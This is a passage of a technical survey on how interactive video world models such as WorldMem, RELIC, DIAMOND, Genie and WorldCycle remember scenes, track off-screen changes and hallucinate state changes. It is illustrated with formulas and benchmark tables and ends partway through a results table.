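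Neither system runs in real time. MemCam needs 4.47 seconds per frame even with compression, and the WorldMem demo needs about one second on an H100, a data-center graphics processor. To reach 24 frames per second, WorldMem would have to be about 24 times faster and MemCam more than 100 times faster.

MemCam's overlap calculation can also mislead because it samples points in space, not on surfaces, and so ignores walls. Two cameras in adjoining rooms can face the same way and overlap strongly even though their views have nothing in common. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) describes VMem, a system that indexes past frames by surfels (small patches of surface), which should prevent some of these mistakes.

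### Why a stored frame can be out of reach

*WorldPlay* (2025) describes a model that retrieves old frames while generating 720p video in real time, at 24 frames per second. For each new chunk of video, it rebuilds the context from the most recent chunks, which keep motion smooth, and a selection of much older frames, which keep the geometry consistent. Frames lose influence as they age, so the program relabels the selected old frames as more recent.

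Its developers distilled the model to reach that speed, and they gave the teacher and the student the same memory context. Without the old frames, the teacher would have had no information favoring the old house over a new one, and a student trained to match it would probably have learned to ignore the frames it retrieves.

Wu, Elflein and colleagues explain why age weakens a frame's influence. Many video transformers mark time by rotating the keys and queries, a method called rotary position embedding. Each pair of numbers in a key turns by an angle proportional to the frame's time, with its own speed $\theta_k$. For a query at time $q$ and a key at time $t$, that pair contributes

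$$a_k = \mathrm{Re}\left(A_k\, e^{i\theta_k (q-t)}\right)$$

to the match, where $A_k$ depends on the content of the two frames. Training covers only a limited range of gaps $q - t$. When the gap grows beyond it, the fastest-turning pairs take on angles that the network has never had to interpret, and their contribution becomes noise. The frame is still in the cache, but attention can no longer find it reliably.

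Compressing old frames by averaging their keys saves space, but it can cause a further loss because keys rotated half a circle apart cancel out. WorldTrace, which Wu, Elflein and colleagues propose, avoids this without retraining the model. It undoes each key's rotation, compresses the keys, then rotates the result to a position inside the trained range. With a window of six, four old entries might always have gaps of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the two newest frames gaps of 1 and 0, however long the rollout has run.

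One version, WorldTrace-Field, averages all older frames in groups. This makes long rollouts smoother but cannot bring back a particular place. The other, WorldTrace-Landmark, keeps single, unaltered frames from moments when the keys change abruptly, which suggests that the player has entered a new scene. Wu, Elflein and colleagues tested it with LoopMem, a set of routes that start and end at the same point. They ran each route from 100 starting scenes in Matrix-Game 2.0 and used CLIP, a network that summarizes a picture's content as numbers, to compare the views on the way back with the matching views on the way out. A score of 1 means the summaries are identical.

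| Route | Ordinary window | WorldTrace-Landmark |
|---|---|---|
| Out and back, 4 chunks each way | 0.859 | 0.922 |
| Out and back, 8 chunks each way | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| Out and back, 16 chunks each way | 0.627 | 0.825 |
| Around a square, 4 chunks per side | 0.666 | 0.799 |
| Turn of 90° on the spot | 0.829 | 0.861 |
| Turn of 360° on the spot | 0.559 | 0.577 |

The benefit grows with the length of the detour but almost disappears on a full turn. Perhaps a full turn brings so many apparently new scenes into view that they push the starting view out of the four slots. Any long journey would also push it out, because the program discards its oldest landmark to make room for the newest. CLIP summaries also capture the kind of scene in a picture better than its exact details. Two different brick houses can have similar summaries, so these scores are stronger evidence that the player returns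 to the right kind of place than that the player returns to the same place.

### Compressing the whole past

RELIC keeps the entire rollout in memory. It stores the most recent latents at full size and shrinks many of the older ones by a factor of two or four along each side, which reduces a 20-second rollout from 120,000 tokens to about 30,000. It also adds the camera's absolute pose to the keys and queries, so attention can match views of the same place without a separate search. RELIC has 14 billion parameters and runs at 16 frames per second on four H100s.

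Storing old frames doesn't ensure that a model will use them, so Hong and colleagues also changed the training. Developers commonly train a fast student model with a teacher model that produces five-second clips, which are too short to teach recall over longer periods. Hong and colleagues extended their teacher's clips to 20 seconds. People who film a walk rarely go back to where they started, so the team recorded about 1,600 minutes of camera movement through 350 scenes made in Unreal Engine, a game engine, with frequent returns to earlier locations. They also made clips that play forward and then backward, so that the later frames repeat the earlier ones.

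Compression only postpones the limit. At 30,000 tokens per 20 seconds, the archive would be back at 120,000 tokens after 80 seconds. Liu and colleagues note that the memory of VRAG, the Minecraft method from the previous section, also grows in proportion to the number of frames.

A memory of fixed size avoids this growth. GIM-World, the model in *Geometry-Aware Implicit Memory for Video World Models* (2026), compresses a history of any length into a fixed number of tokens. During training, a second network that has already learned to reconstruct 3D scenes teaches the memory to preserve their structure. On the MIND benchmark, GIM-World did better than both stored geometry and other compressed memories. But as the player explores, the same number of tokens has to cover more of the world, so the memory must eventually lose some detail. *From Generation to Simulation* warns that memories of this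 kind may fade as rollouts get longer.

### Storing the geometry

Some developers build an explicit 3D record of the places the model has generated. The idea of a separate spatial memory goes back at least to *Learning to Simulate Dynamic Environments with GameGAN* (2020), which gave its network a grid of memory cells and a pointer that moved across the grid with the player. The memory was meant to keep streets and buildings unchanged when the player came back.

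*Video World Models with Long-term Spatial Memory* (Wu, Yang et al., 2025) stores a 3D point cloud of the scene. After each new stretch of video, a reconstruction network estimates where every visible surface lies, and the program adds those surfaces to the cloud. To generate the next stretch, the program renders the cloud from the new camera position and gives the result to the video model as a guide. The model also receives the last five frames, for motion, and a few older frames, for details the points are too sparse to capture.

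The program divides space into small cells and averages the evidence about each one. If $D$ is the estimated distance from a cell to the nearest surface, $W$ is the weight of the evidence so far, and a new frame gives distance $d$ with weight $w$, then

$$D' = \frac{W D + w d}{W + w}, \qquad W' = W + w$$

The program gets nearly the same distance for a wall in every frame, so its estimate settles. It filters out a walking dog because the dog's distances conflict between frames.

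Wu, Yang and colleagues tested recall by moving the camera along a path and back again, using test videos from a set of 500. Their model, which is guided by point clouds, reached a PSNR of 19.10 between matching views. The best of three other systems guided by point clouds reached 12.16, which means its squared error was about five times larger. The researchers still describe their result as far from perfect.

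The 3D record is accurate only if the reconstruction is. If the camera moves too far or turns too abruptly between frames, the reconstructed surfaces no longer line up. The filter then misclassifies solid walls as moving objects and deletes them, which leaves very few points to guide the model. Wu, Yang and colleagues show this failure in a scene of Spider-Man swinging between skyscrapers. The method also requires frames that are good enough to reconstruct, and it does not solve drift in picture quality.

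### Remembering is more than replaying

All of these tests measure whether a place looks the same when the player returns. Object permanence also requires the model to keep track of changes. If the player breaks a window, it must still be broken when the player comes back. Things that change by themselves, such as melting ice or an enemy walking down a corridor, must keep changing while the player looks elsewhere.

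Replaying stored frames works well for untouched scenery, but it can undo the player's changes. Suppose a player looks at an intact window for 30 frames, breaks it, and leaves four frames later. The archive now holds 30 views of the intact window and four of the broken one, all from nearly the same position. When the player returns, a program that chooses frames by overlap alone will usually retrieve an intact window, because all the views overlap about equally and most show it intact. WorldMem's timestamps could help because the network can learn to favor the latest view. The WorldMem project page compares revisits with and without timestamps.

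Averaged geometry has a similar weakness. If 90 frames show a wall and the next 10 show a gap where it stood, the formula gives those 10 frames only a tenth of the weight, so the wall stays almost in place in the memory. Training can strengthen the tendency to replay old views. RELIC's scenes were static, and in a clip that plays forward and then backward, every place looks the same the second time. A model trained on such clips learns to always reproduce the old view when the camera returns to a place.

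*WorldCraft* (2026) addresses this conflict. It lets a user specify a path that an object can keep following after the camera turns away. When the camera returns, the KV cache still holds the object at its old position, so the model receives two contradictory locations. WorldCraft therefore hides the frames from just before the object left the screen if they show a similar view to the new one. The model can still get the object's appearance from the other stored frames. This handles a known change, but the user has to supply the path.

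Stored frames can't show what happened to something after it left the screen. In *LiveWorld*, Duan, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a dog eating its food. If the player looks away and comes back later, an ordinary memory retrieves the dog in mid-bite, although it should have finished by then. *Out of Sight but Not Out of Mind* (2026) found the same problem when it tested existing methods on videos of people and objects that leave the view and return. The models tended to freeze or distort the moving subjects.

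### Memory that keeps changing

The survey *From Pixels to States* (2026) separates memories that record the past from memories that estimate the present. Most of the second kind are recent.

LiveWorld divides the world into a static background, which it stores as a cloud of points, and moving things such as the dog. When a detector finds a moving thing, the program places a virtual camera, called a monitor, at that spot. After the player leaves, the video model keeps generating the monitor's view. The program converts this hidden video into moving 3D points, and when the player returns, it draws the points' current positions into the guide for the next frames. The system updates the world and draws it in separate steps, much as a game engine does. Duan and colleagues report that LiveWorld clearly outperformed earlier systems on LiveBench, a test they designed for changes that happen off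 screen.

This design has several limits. Every monitor requires generating another video, so the program caps their number and discards the one farthest from the player. A text prompt describes what the dog is expected to do, so something outside the video model has to predict it. A lake that should be melting may count as background and stay frozen. Each monitor also runs its own rollout, which can drift like any other while the player isn't there to see it.

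*Momentum* (2026) treats background and moving things the same way. Its model generates synchronized videos from a set of reference cameras that cover a region, and these videos serve as the state of the world. A second component uses them to generate what the player sees. Adding more cameras extends the world. This design could in principle show melting ice as easily as a moving dog, if a reference camera faces it.

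*From Pixels to States* describes PERSIST as updating a complete latent 3D state of the scene over time and generating guide frames from it. ActWorld uses a simpler method, keeping the frames that show an event changing an object. This suits the broken window better than the melting ice, which keeps changing off screen. *Out of Sight but Not Out of Mind* proposes HyDRA, which searches the memory for cues about a hidden subject's appearance and motion so that the subject can continue along its path when it reappears.

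*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) suggests that training is part of the difficulty. It tested V-JEPA, a network that predicts the latents of hidden parts of a video but does not generate pictures. A ball rolled behind a block, and the test checked whether the network's prediction for the hidden area was closer to a world with the ball or to one without it. The released network lost the ball, but versions trained on similar scenes with hidden areas kept it, at three network sizes. This shows that such a network can learn to keep a hidden ball in the kind of simple animation it was trained on, but it doesn't show that the network would keep a hidden house in an open world.

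These systems are mostly designed to generate a plausible current state. In many worlds that is enough, because nobody can say exactly where a real dog would be after a minute out of view. In a game with fixed rules, however, there may be only one right answer. If a fuse burns for ten seconds, a player who returns after eleven should find that the bomb has exploded. A model with a learned memory gets this right only if it has learned the rule and tracks time correctly while the fuse is out of view.

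### When memory makes things worse

More memory does not always improve a rollout. *Memory Tax* (2026) compared several kinds of memory in world models and concluded that the extra processing can introduce losses that offset the benefit. Gao and colleagues found with LingBot-World-Infinity that discarding stale or unrelated entries from the cache made generation faster and the frames more coherent. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, states the general principle that a model's state improves when it keeps what its task needs and drops what interferes.

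*Spatial Memory Intelligence* (2026) uses a separate model to interpret the scene and choose which views to store and retrieve. This model may select better frames than a method based on overlap alone, but its errors can also affect the generated world.

An archive of generated frames also preserves the generator's mistakes. If the picture had already drifted when the program stored a frame, retrieving that frame brings the drift back. *WAM-Sim0.1* (2026), a driving simulator, records each vehicle's appearance when it first comes into view and never overwrites the entry. This keeps later errors out of the record, but it also keeps out real changes, so a car dented in a collision would still be recorded as undamaged. A memory that accepted updates could record the dent, but it could also record one that the model had drawn by mistake.

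## Why do generated worlds show changes that the actions did not cause?

A dent that a model draws by mistake is an example of uncaused change, also called hallucinated state change. Such changes can appear even when the picture is sharp and every relevant frame is still in the context window, so neither blur nor forgetting explains them.

DIAMOND's Counter-Strike model is an early and well-documented case. In *Diffusion for World Modeling*, Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024) trained it on 87 hours of people playing the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* on a single map. One diffusion model generates each frame at 56 by 30 pixels, and a second enlarges it to 280 by 150. People can walk around the generated map with keyboard and mouse at about ten frames per second.

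Alonso and colleagues report that rollouts can stay stable for hundreds of steps but drift more easily in parts of the map that players seldom visit. When the player walks up to a wall or loses sight of the surroundings, the model may forget the current state and generate a different weapon or another part of the map. Drift and forgetting do not explain a third failure, in which a player who keeps pressing the jump key keeps rising in mid-air, unlike in the real game.

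### Actions that are rare in the training data

Alonso and colleagues trace the jumps to the recordings, in which the view nearly always rises after a player presses the jump key. In the actual game, a jump works only from the ground. But players rarely press the key in mid-air, so a broader rule, that pressing the key always raises the view, almost always predicts the same next frame. If a fraction $f$ of the training steps includes a mid-air press, and the broader rule adds an error $\delta$ to each of them, the average error rises by only $f\delta$. When $f$ is one in 100,000, learning the game's actual rule barely reduces the network's average error.

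Models much larger than the Counter-Strike model still go wrong on rare actions. On the project page for *Diffusion for World Modeling*, its developers expected more data and computing power to fix many of its flaws, apart from those due to its short memory. WorldPlay has 8 billion parameters, about 20 times as many as the Counter-Strike model. In *WorldCycle*, Gu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested WorldPlay on simple movements, such as walking forward, and composite ones, such as walking forward while turning, which its training videos rarely showed. Over rollouts of the same length, an automatic evaluator gave it 0.635 out of 1 for following the simple actions and 0.136 for the composite ones. LingBot-World-Infinity, also known as LingBot-World v2, scored 0.464 and 0.414, so it followed the simple actions less well than WorldPlay but lost little on the composite ones.

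*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) argues that such errors concentrate where training data are thin. One example is a *Pong* ball that teleports back into play after a point. Hansen and Wang trained a 350-million-parameter model on 200 simulated tasks, from robot arms to arcade games, and kept the real simulators for comparison. The 20 largest tasks supplied 26% of all frames, and the 20 smallest supplied 0.7%. When they continued training with every task sampled equally often, rollouts improved by 0.88 decibels and the model responded more strongly to its actions.

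On ten tasks that the model had not been trained on, its rollouts were 12.4 decibels worse than repeating the last frame. After further training on 50 attempts per task, collected by a program that targeted situations where the model seemed unreliable, they were 3 decibels better than that baseline. Much of the original failure came from the autoencoder. When Hansen and Wang retrained only the dynamics model, on attempts with random actions, the score relative to the baseline improved only from −12.4 to −11.3 decibels. An autoencoder that was not trained on a certain maze may reconstruct it with the walls of a maze from its training data, so the rollout starts in the wrong maze.

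Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue". This explanation fits the mid-air jumps well. But they studied simulated control tasks and acknowledge that the result may not hold in settings where the model can't observe everything.

### State that the picture does not show

More data of the same kind cannot help if two situations look identical but require different outcomes. *From Pixels to States* gives the example of a strike that either kills or wounds, depending on how much health the target has left. If no health bar is on screen, the network would have to count the earlier blows, and some of them may no longer be in its context window.

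The program can lose even visible information when it compresses a frame. At 56 by 30 pixels, an ammunition count in a corner of the *Counter-Strike* screen would be about one pixel tall. Alonso and colleagues also compared DIAMOND on Atari games with IRIS, an earlier model that converts each frame into symbols from a fixed list. In an IRIS rollout of *Asterix*, an enemy became a reward, then an enemy, then a reward again over four consecutive frames. The two differ by only a few pixels, but the player should collect one and avoid the other. DIAMOND, which generates the pixels directly, did not make this mistake.

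*State World Models* (Zhang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden state with 50 pairs of cases. The two cases in a pair share the same first frame and action but differ in a hidden value, so the rules require different endings. For example, a player who tries to open a locked chest should succeed only with the key. The text prompt stated the hidden value and the relevant rule, so the models did not have to infer either one. An automatic judge identified each video's ending from sampled frames. A pair counts as correct only if both endings are correct, because a model that always opens the chest would get half of the endings right.

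| Model | Single endings correct | Both endings in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | 66% | 32% |
| Wan2.2 | 65% | 32% |
| Echo-WM Flash | 57% | 26% |
| LingBot-World v2 | 48% | 16% |
| WorldPlay | 9% | 0% |
| MiniMax-H3 with a rule engine | 96% | 92% |

MiniMax-H3 and Wan2.2 are ordinary video generators, and the next three are interactive. WorldPlay usually showed neither the right ending nor the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues instructed each interactive model through its usual controls, so WorldPlay's score may partly reflect controls designed for moving a camera.

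The last row shows their remedy, in which a coding agent first writes the world's variables and rules as a program. When the player acts, the program works out the outcome, updates the variables, and sends the video model an instruction and, in the full version, a rough 3D preview of the scene. Just adding the required ending to MiniMax-H3's prompt raised its score on pairs from 32% to 64%, but the forbidden ending still appeared at some point in 70% of the videos. With the rule engine, it appeared in only 2%. But the benchmark tests one action at a time, so it doesn't measure how well the video stays consistent with the engine over a long session.

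Another drawback of the rule engine is that someone has to specify the rules, as in conventional games. *StatePlay* (2026) avoids this by training a model to predict health, timers and skill meters along with the frames, but tests it on only one game, *Street Fighter 3*. *Programmable World Model* (2026) argues that a predicted state can itself be wrong, and that its errors may accumulate over a long session. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) finds that results such as StatePlay's support the particular components tested, not the correctness of the complete game state.

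### Several possible outcomes

Sometimes the past really does leave the next frame open. In the Atari game *Boxing*, the agent controls the white boxer and the game controls the black one. When Alonso and colleagues generated each frame in a single denoising pass, the black boxer came out blurred. If the possible next frames are $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average:

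$$\hat{x} = \sum_k p_k x_k$$

If the boxer could step left or right, this average shows a faint boxer on each side. With several passes, the model drew a sharp boxer in one position. The white boxer was sharp in both versions because the model received that boxer's actions as input.

Sampling one likely move is the right way to generate an opponent's behavior. *COMBAT* (2026) relies on this because its model generates the opponent's behavior from the player's actions alone. A model of a game with several human players could instead receive all of their actions. The *Counter-Strike 2* recordings used for *WorldCast* (2026), a multiplayer world model, include the control inputs of all ten players.

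Errors arise when the rules determine the outcome but the model still generates one that is merely likely. Results from the test by Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens. MiniMax-H3 got 66% of single endings right. If its successes in the two halves of a pair had been independent, it would have got both right in about 44% of pairs ($0.66^2$), but it did so in only 32%. Wan2.2, Echo-WM Flash and LingBot-World v2 also got both halves right less often than they would have if their successes were independent. A model would show this pattern if it tended to generate one favored ending for each scene whatever the hidden value was, since that ending would be right in one half of the pair and wrong in the other.

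Unlikely events can also happen by chance. Suppose that in each frame there is a one-in-10,000 chance that an intruder appears. The chance of at least one intruder in $n$ frames is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

At 24 frames per second, this comes to 13% after one minute and 35% after three. The ghost in the Genie 2 garden may have been such a draw. Once the ghost is in the history, the next frames will probably keep showing it, because it would be even less likely to vanish at once.

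### Camera movement, object movement and real change

If a balloon suddenly fills more of the picture, the player may have walked toward it, it may have floated closer, or someone may have inflated it. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ appears in the picture with width

$$w = \frac{fW}{Z}$$

where $f$ is a constant of the camera. When the camera moves forward by $\Delta$, the width becomes $fW/(Z-\Delta)$. It becomes exactly the same if the balloon moves toward the camera by $\Delta$, or if it stays put and grows by a factor of $Z/(Z-\Delta)$. Only the surroundings and the player's action reveal which of these happened.

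Training on more ordinary video, which does not record the actions, does not fully solve the problem. Kim points out that a model trained only to predict recorded events can learn which events occur together without learning what would have followed a different action.

Distance is ambiguous too. The balloon's apparent growth depends on $\Delta/Z$, so a long step toward a distant balloon looks the same as a short step toward a near one. A network that stores no distances may therefore move the player a different distance each time they press the same key.

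Gu and colleagues check for this with two tests whose correct results are known in advance, so neither requires a recording for comparison. In the closure test, the player makes a series of movements and then undoes them in reverse order. For example, walking forward and then backward by the same amount should restore the starting view. In the repetition test, the player goes through the same closed loop several times, and every round should look like the first. The same action should move the camera equally far at any point in the rollout.

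They built a benchmark, CycleBench, from 380 starting images and 47 routes. A program matches points between frames that should be identical and measures how far apart they lie. Gu and colleagues describe the unit as pixels, but the values are so small that they are presumably fractions of the picture's size. Lower is better:

| Model | Last frame vs. first, 125 frames | Way back vs. way out, 125 frames | Later rounds vs. first round, 125 frames | Last frame vs. first, 253 frames |
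|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-World v2 | 0.198 | 0.143 | 0.085 | 0.227 |
| WorldPlay | 0.076 | 0.057 | 0.066 | 0.092 |
| WorldCompass | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.048 |
| WorldCycle | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.038 |

LingBot-World v2 is the largest of the four models, with 14 billion parameters, but it did worst on every measure, so size alone does not solve the problem. WorldPlay's closure error rose to 0.302 at 381 frames.

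Uneven steps, drift and forgetting can all keep a rollout from returning to its starting view, so the failure to return is not enough to identify the cause. In one five-round WorldPlay rollout, the sky turned white and strange lines appeared in it, which looks like ordinary degradation.

### Training a model to come back

WorldCycle uses the two tests as a reward for reinforcement learning, which trains the video model itself rather than an agent inside its world. Gu and colleagues started from WorldPlay and about 4,000 captioned images. For each image, the training program picks a series of actions, appends its reversal, and has the model generate 16 rollouts. It then scores each rollout. Training makes denoising steps like those in the better rollouts more likely and those like the steps in the worse rollouts less likely.

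With $m$ actions out and $m$ back, frame $i$ on the way out should match frame $2m-i$ on the way back. The closure reward is

$$R_{\text{closure}} = \frac{1}{m+1}\sum_{i=0}^{m} \exp\left[-\alpha\, d(o_i, o_{2m-i})\right]$$

where $d$ is the average distance between matching points in the two frames and $\alpha$ sets how strictly the reward punishes it. For two steps forward and two back, the program compares the first frame with the fifth and the second with the fourth. Comparing frames all along the route shows where the rollout started to go wrong, while a comparison of the two ends would only show that it did. The repetition reward has the same form, but compares each frame of a later round with the frame at the same point of the first round.

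A model could get a perfect score on both the closure and repetition rewards by ignoring every action and showing a still picture. Gu and colleagues therefore add rewards for following the actions and for picture quality. They also vary the length of the loops, because otherwise the model might learn when to turn around instead of how to undo a movement. For the first 300 steps, they leave out the repetition reward, since comparing rounds means little until the model can complete one. Training with both rewards from the start gave slightly worse results.

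The finished model cut WorldPlay's closure error by about two thirds at 125 frames and by nearly half at 381. Accuracy on composite actions rose from 0.136 to 0.553. The training used no videos of these actions, but the program could still score them because reversed composite actions have a known result.

Only part of this improvement comes from closed loops. WorldCompass, an earlier method that also starts from WorldPlay but rewards short clips separately, had already halved WorldPlay's closure error at 125 frames. WorldCycle reduced the remaining closure error by 32%, and the error between the way out and the way back by 44%. At 381 frames, WorldCycle's accuracy in following actions was only 0.095, compared with WorldPlay's 0.073. Both models had scored well above 0.6 at 253 frames, so the way the evaluator handles long videos may partly explain the abrupt fall.

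Like LIVE, WorldCycle depends on actions that can be undone. Gu and colleagues say it cannot handle deformed objects or lasting changes of state, which would include an opened chest or a fired bullet. WorldCycle can therefore make a player's steps more even, but it offers no direct way to teach a model that a chest needs a key.

### Why these errors are hard to notice

A hallucinated change can look normal in every frame. For example, a video can smoothly show a closed chest opening, and a viewer would have to know that the player had no key to see the mistake. Similarly, a single frame of a player high above the ground does not show that the player jumped twice. A viewer can detect these errors only by comparing the video with the actions so far and with the rules.

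Common measures of video quality do not include this comparison. In the 125-frame test, LingBot-World v2 had the best picture quality score but also the largest closure error. WorldPlay tied with WorldCycle on motion smoothness, at 0.985, and scored slightly better on flicker, but its closure error was three times WorldCycle's.

Hansen and Wang use two checks that don't depend on how the video looks. First, they shuffle the actions among recordings. If the error in predicting the next frame rises by less than 10%, they conclude that the model largely ignores the actions. Second, they generate the same next frame several times from different random noise and measure how much the results disagree. After correcting for the amount of motion in the scene, they found that this disagreement closely tracked the actual error on 9,000 sequences, with a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value.

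The second check can mislead, however. Results can differ for a legitimate reason, as with the black boxer, whose next move is truly uncertain. Results can also all be wrong in the same way. For example, a network that has learned that the jump key always lifts the player would probably draw the same impossible jump every time.

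## How long do current systems stay consistent when tested?

Developers usually report consistency in minutes, but the number can refer to any of three things. Session length is how long a product lets a rollout run. Visual memory is how long something can stay off screen and still come back unchanged. Overall consistency is how long the world stays visibly coherent. A product could end sessions after one minute even though its world would have stayed coherent for three, or allow hour-long sessions even though everything changes after a few seconds off screen.

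### What Google claims for Genie

Genie 2 could in theory run for a minute, but Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that it often started to hallucinate much earlier. Jackson (2025), in *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, puts the limit at 20 seconds.

For Genie 3, Parker-Holder and Fruchter claim consistency for "a few minutes". Jackson reports that its visual memory is shorter, covering up to a minute of its own output. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds* shows a Google DeepMind demonstration in which the trees beside an ancient gate look the same at the start, after 20 seconds and after 40 seconds. This fits a one-minute memory, but the company chose the example.

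TechSpot's *Google's Genie 3 AI can generate playable worlds* is less favorable. It reports from a Google talk at GDC, a conference for game developers, that a Genie 3 world stays consistent for about a minute and then quickly turns into chaotic, hallucinated graphics. The speaker may have meant visual memory, and the reporter may have taken it for overall consistency. Public sessions were capped at 60 seconds, too short to check this, until Google raised the cap in November 2026. Google now also lets users link several worlds into a longer journey, but that doesn't show how long any one world stays consistent.

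In a16z speedrun's *Inside Google DeepMind's Quest to Build Infinite Digital Worlds*, the Genie team says that dynamic scenes in Genie 3 tend to work less well, and that their motion tends to diminish while image quality holds up. A test that checks only for sharpness would miss this failure.

The published figures for Genie 4 range from about one minute to "a few minutes". Google DeepMind promises a few minutes of continuous interaction, whereas Mynavi News gives about one minute and cites the official model page, which may have changed between the October preview and the November release. The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. This implies a one-minute limit for Genie 3, which matches its visual memory and old session cap but not the several minutes of consistency that Google DeepMind claimed for it.

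Google's announcements are also hard to reconcile. On November 18, 2026, Google listed "long-term scene permanence" among the challenges it was still working on. A day later, it told developers in *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* that Gemini's reasoning keeps the world state "consistent and coherent throughout". The first statement is more credible because it agrees with the limitations listed on the model's page. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* criticizes drifting details and objects that abruptly change or vanish, but its criticism closely follows that list and is not a separate test.

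### What Gemini can and cannot check

When a user types a change into a running Genie 4 world, Gemini first adapts the request to the current scene. Google DeepMind says Gemini 3.8 Flash plans longer chains of events, checks the frames for each step, and changes its plan if a person interferes.

One of the company's examples begins with a peacock in an open box and a magician. If the goal is to make the peacock disappear, Gemini might write a plan in which the magician covers the box with a cloth, waves a hand and lifts the cloth. If the user makes the bird jump out before the box is covered, Gemini can detect this in the frames and write a new plan.

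This should help keep events in a sensible order. A language model could also keep track of a fact that no frame shows, such as that the peacock is under the cloth. But in the robotics experiment, the only version Google DeepMind describes in any detail, the plan reaches Genie 4 as text captions, which leave out most of what a frame shows. The published descriptions mention changing the plan but not removing faulty frames, which the user in a live session would already have seen.

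Google's announcements include no figures comparing Genie 4 with and without this supervision, and no independent test of its consistency seems to have appeared. Developers have had API access since November 19, so outsiders could now run one. For now, the measurements come from models that researchers can download.

### Tests with a fixed route

Most benchmarks for world models are too short to show the failures described in the earlier sections. *WorldProbe* (Wang, Peng et al., 2026) compares seven of them. Four use videos of ten seconds or less, including iWorld-Bench, which has the most cases (4,900, each 7.6 seconds long). A fifth, WBench, measures length in turns of interaction, and only 12% of its cases go beyond four turns.

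*MIND* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a longer test that uses recordings with a known correct result. Volunteers moved through more than 40 Unreal Engine 5 environments, and the researchers saved 250 videos, half in first person and half in third person, with the action and camera position for every frame.

In the memory test, the model first receives a recorded stretch of a video. In the first-person videos that share one set of controls, this stretch averages about 1,100 frames, or 46 seconds. The model then receives the volunteer's next actions and has to generate what the camera would show, on average for another 3,400 frames, or about 140 seconds. The route returns to places from the recorded stretch. If $\hat{f}_{T+i}$ is a generated frame, $f_{T+i}$ the real one, and $k$ the number of generated frames, the error is

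$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{memory}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left\lVert \hat{f}_{T+i} - f_{T+i} \right\rVert^2$$

This measure is objective, but it heavily penalizes small shifts. For example, a fence might have white slats and black gaps of equal width, with white counted as 1 and black as 0. If a model remembers the fence perfectly but draws it half a slat too far to the left, half the pixels are wrong and the mean squared error is 0.5. A plain gray picture, with every pixel at 0.5, has an error of 0.25. A model that has forgotten the fence can therefore score better than one that remembers it. Like other comparisons with a recording, this measure also penalizes legitimate inventions.

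MIND's second test doesn't need a recording. The model follows ten simple paths out and back, and the program compares matching frames, as in the closure test from WorldCycle. Each movement lasts 24 frames. At 0.7 degrees per frame, one of the speeds in the collection, a turn covers about 17 degrees, so much of the starting view never leaves the screen. This makes the test better at revealing uneven steps than forgetting. To catch models that ignore the actions, Ye and colleagues also measure whether the camera moved as instructed. They repeat some scenes with five combinations of walking and turning speed, and conclude that current models have trouble with long-term memory and unfamiliar speeds.

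LoopNav, by Lian and colleagues (2025), sends the camera around set loops of up to 50 blocks in Minecraft. It scores only the return trip, which is sensible because a model can generate any scenery on the way out but should show the same places when the camera comes back. The 144 cases run to about 1,200 frames, according to Wang and colleagues. But LoopNav covers only Minecraft, and Ye and colleagues object that an agent walking in loops doesn't move as people do.

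WorldMark (Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 500 cases of up to 60 seconds in more varied scenes. It combines camera routes from templates and, like LoopNav, checks memory by comparing pairs of frames from the same camera position. MBench (2026) tests only memory. Wang and colleagues classify it as a test that uses predefined loops.

A fixed route has the advantage of giving every model the same task. However, a model that generates its own surroundings may put a wall across the route. Following the route then sends the camera into the wall, and the rest of the test measures how the model responds to an impossible command.

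### Letting an agent steer

WorldProbe replaces the fixed route with an agent that chooses its camera movements while the video model is running. Each of the 164 cases consists of a starting image and a written goal. The goals fall into four families, each with its own time range:

- approaching a partly hidden target without running into anything, for 10 to 60 seconds
- following a road or corridor that has no set end, for 20 to 120 seconds
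- looking at the same scene from different sides, for 20 to 90 seconds
- exploring one new region after another, for 30 to 180 seconds

After every chunk of video, the agent receives the goal and some recent frames and picks the next movement. The agent is Qwen3.6-27B, a vision-language model (a language model that can also take pictures as input). Because such models are weak at spatial reasoning, Wang and colleagues add two programs. One tracks the target from frame to frame and gives the agent the target's position. The other estimates how much free space lies ahead. If that space is no greater than the distance the camera moved during the last chunk, the program cancels the forward step and turns the camera toward the target.

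The researchers measured four things across more than 1,600 rollouts from ten models that anyone can download. The rollouts total about 800 minutes and took about four days to generate on 24 data-center GPUs.

Three networks rate the sharpness and cleanness of single frames to measure picture quality. A vision-language model rates each frame's content from 0 to 10 on whether the geometry is possible, whether the objects are intact, and how rich the scene is. Neither measure compares a frame with earlier ones, so a frame can get the highest scores even if a house in it has changed into a different house.

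The memory score requires frames that show the same place. A program called ViPE estimates the camera's path from the video. The benchmark then selects up to five viewpoints at least three meters apart. For each viewpoint, it selects up to eight frames taken from nearly the same position and at least eight seconds apart. The vision-language model compares these frames and rates how consistent the scene, layout, objects and textures are.

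For the evolution score, the model receives frames from the whole rollout and a summary of the camera commands. It rates how plausibly objects and the scene develop, whether the physics makes sense, and whether the actions explain what happens. This score comes closest to measuring the uncaused changes described in the previous section.

### The results

The table lists the models from oldest to newest. The two middle columns show the average change per minute, with both scales converted to ten points. The pass rate appears to be the share of cases whose rollout was long enough and free of severe faults.

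| Model | Pass rate | Picture quality per minute | Content per minute | Memory (0–10) | Evolution (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-Game 2.0 | 73.2% | −0.5 | −3.7 | 4.01 | 3.56 |
| WorldPlay (Hunyuan version) | 81.1% | −2.0 | −4.3 | 5.37 | 3.57 |
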